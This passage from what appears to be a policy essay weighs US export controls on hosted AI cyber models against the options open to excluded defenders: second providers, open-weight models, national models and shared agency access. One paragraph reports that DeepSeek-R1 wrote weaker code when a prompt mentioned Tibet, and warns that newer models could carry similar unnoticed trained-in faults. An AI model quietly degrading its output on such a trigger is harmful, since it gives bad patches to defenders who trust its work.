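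Data on which tools attackers used in real attacks would be among the most useful evidence for judging whether the safeguards on hosted models hold attackers back. If most AI-assisted attackers use open-weight models and succeed, the safeguards mainly burden defenders. If many of them first try hosted models, get blocked and then fail with weaker ones, the safeguards work. Providers can see the blocked attempts but not what happens next, so they would need to compare records with the teams that investigate break-ins.

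The other is how long defenders take to repair the flaws that a new model finds. Suppose a hosted model finds 1,000 serious flaws, and an open-weight model can find and exploit them six months later. If defenders have repaired 900 by then, the delay has prevented a lot of harm. If they have repaired only 200 because most of them couldn't get the hosted model, the delay has mainly postponed the harm. No one seems to have published such figures for a whole industry.

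### What can excluded defenders use instead?

A defender who can't get a particular model has four main alternatives. The table compares them.

| Alternative | Cost | Capability gap | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second US provider | Another contract and another round of checks | Small, if the defender gets the top tier | One US government could restrict both |
| An open-weight model | Low running costs, but skilled staff and perhaps hardware | About 4 to 7 months, more for exploits | Faults in the model that its users haven't found |
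| A national model | Probably the highest | Unknown, but probably large | Reliance on a weaker tool |
| Shared access through an agency | Long negotiations, but little for each member | None for the agency | One cut-off affects every member |

**A second provider** helps most when the problem is one company's policy. ENISA received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it got Mythos 5. heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* cites reports that JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs cut off Claude for their Hong Kong staff because of Anthropic's terms. Google is the most likely replacement, as it says its AI products are available in Hong Kong.

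Having a second provider helps less when the US government is the cause of the limits. In late June the limits on Anthropic's models and on GPT-5.6 overlapped, so a European company that had contracts with both providers but was on neither list would have had to use their older models.

**Open-weight models** are cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek got much less far in the attack, so its low price per run overstates its advantage. On shorter tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12.

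These estimates use the Chinese developers' advertised prices. A defender who doesn't want to send details of its weak points to a server in China would have to pay another host or run the model itself. Nobody could then withdraw the model or read the prompts. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach.

The risks are harder to estimate. DeepSeek-R1 wrote weaker code when a prompt mentioned Tibet, and a newer model could have a similar fault that nobody has noticed. This risk is manageable for the request in the four-defender example, because the tester can see whether the exploit works on the server. It is more serious when the model writes a patch, because a bad one can look fine.

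**National models** would give a country the most control, but few countries could build one that competes. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* notes that the EU has no domestic equivalent of Mythos. The two open-weight models that AISI chose as candidates for the lead in cyber ability were both Chinese. A government could adapt one of them and run it on its own servers far more cheaply than it could build a model from scratch. But it would start months behind the leading models and keep whatever the Chinese developer had trained into the model.

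**Shared access** lets one trusted body use the strongest model on behalf of many others. ENISA could, for example, check software that hospitals across Europe rely on and share the fixes. The EU has announced only that the agency is testing Mythos 5, so it isn't clear whether member states will benefit this way. The arrangement was also slow to set up, with access coming more than three months after Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in May to negotiate.

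Google's early-access offer to Japan is broader because it includes private companies as well as government agencies. This spreads the benefit further than a single agency could, but all the recipients would depend on the same American supplier. A central agency also collects a list of its members' unrepaired flaws, which would be a valuable target for a foreign spy service.

For most excluded defenders, it is probably sensible to use a hosted model for daily work and keep a downloaded one as a backup. The backup is useful only if the team has tested it before an emergency and knows which jobs it does badly. A bank or a ministry can afford this, but a small clinic with one technician would do better to rely on a security company or a national agency.

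### The dispute over digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to run and protect its digital systems without depending on decisions made abroad. The June order made this a practical concern for security planning, because Europeans lost access to an AI model they used after a letter from Washington. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) links access to such models with institutional capacity, and a ministry without skilled staff would indeed gain little from owning one.

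The United States wants control because Mythos can help an enemy break into American systems, and the government can't easily check who uses an account in another country. It also wants to strengthen its own systems first, as the official who spoke to Axios in June made clear.

Limited computing power is another reason to restrict access. In spring 2026 the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, officials were concerned about security and also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. When capacity is short, each new customer abroad may slow the service for American agencies. A supplier state could therefore put foreign defenders last even if it trusts them.

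Other states care most about reliability. A water company can plan around a tool it doesn't have, but losing one overnight during an incident is much worse. The European Commission responded to the order by saying such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). By July European companies were unsure what to expect, and RUSI's *AI cyber tools’ exploding costs and guardrails leave European companies ‘bewildered’* (2026) raised the possibility that US export controls would lead to releases in even more stages.

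Controls on access can also work against American interests. Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton administration, told Stokel-Walker that the United States harms its own security if a lack of good tools weakens its allies' critical infrastructure. An attack on a European port or payment system can quickly affect American companies.

Swire compared the order with the 1990s, when the United States treated encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, before loosening many of the rules later in the decade. The comparison is useful, but encryption mainly protects data, while Mythos can also be used to attack. The United States also couldn't recall encryption software once it had crossed a border, whereas a provider can withdraw a hosted model from every foreign user within hours. Controls on hosted models are therefore more effective than the old encryption rules, and more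 disruptive for allies.

The American case is strongest for new models with few safeguards, at least until officials have tested them. It is weaker for tools that allied defenders already use, particularly if the government acts without warning. Commerce showed on June 26 that it could exempt named organisations and their foreign employees. It could have put allied security agencies on that list too, although it would have had to trust those agencies' security.

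Access is still uncertain. When Commerce lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Allies could ask for advance notice, such as 90 days for hospitals, grid operators and public agencies that have already passed verification, to give them time to move to a backup. This would ordinarily be a small burden on the United States. Washington would presumably insist on an exception for emergencies, which could have applied in June, when it treated the model itself as an emergency.
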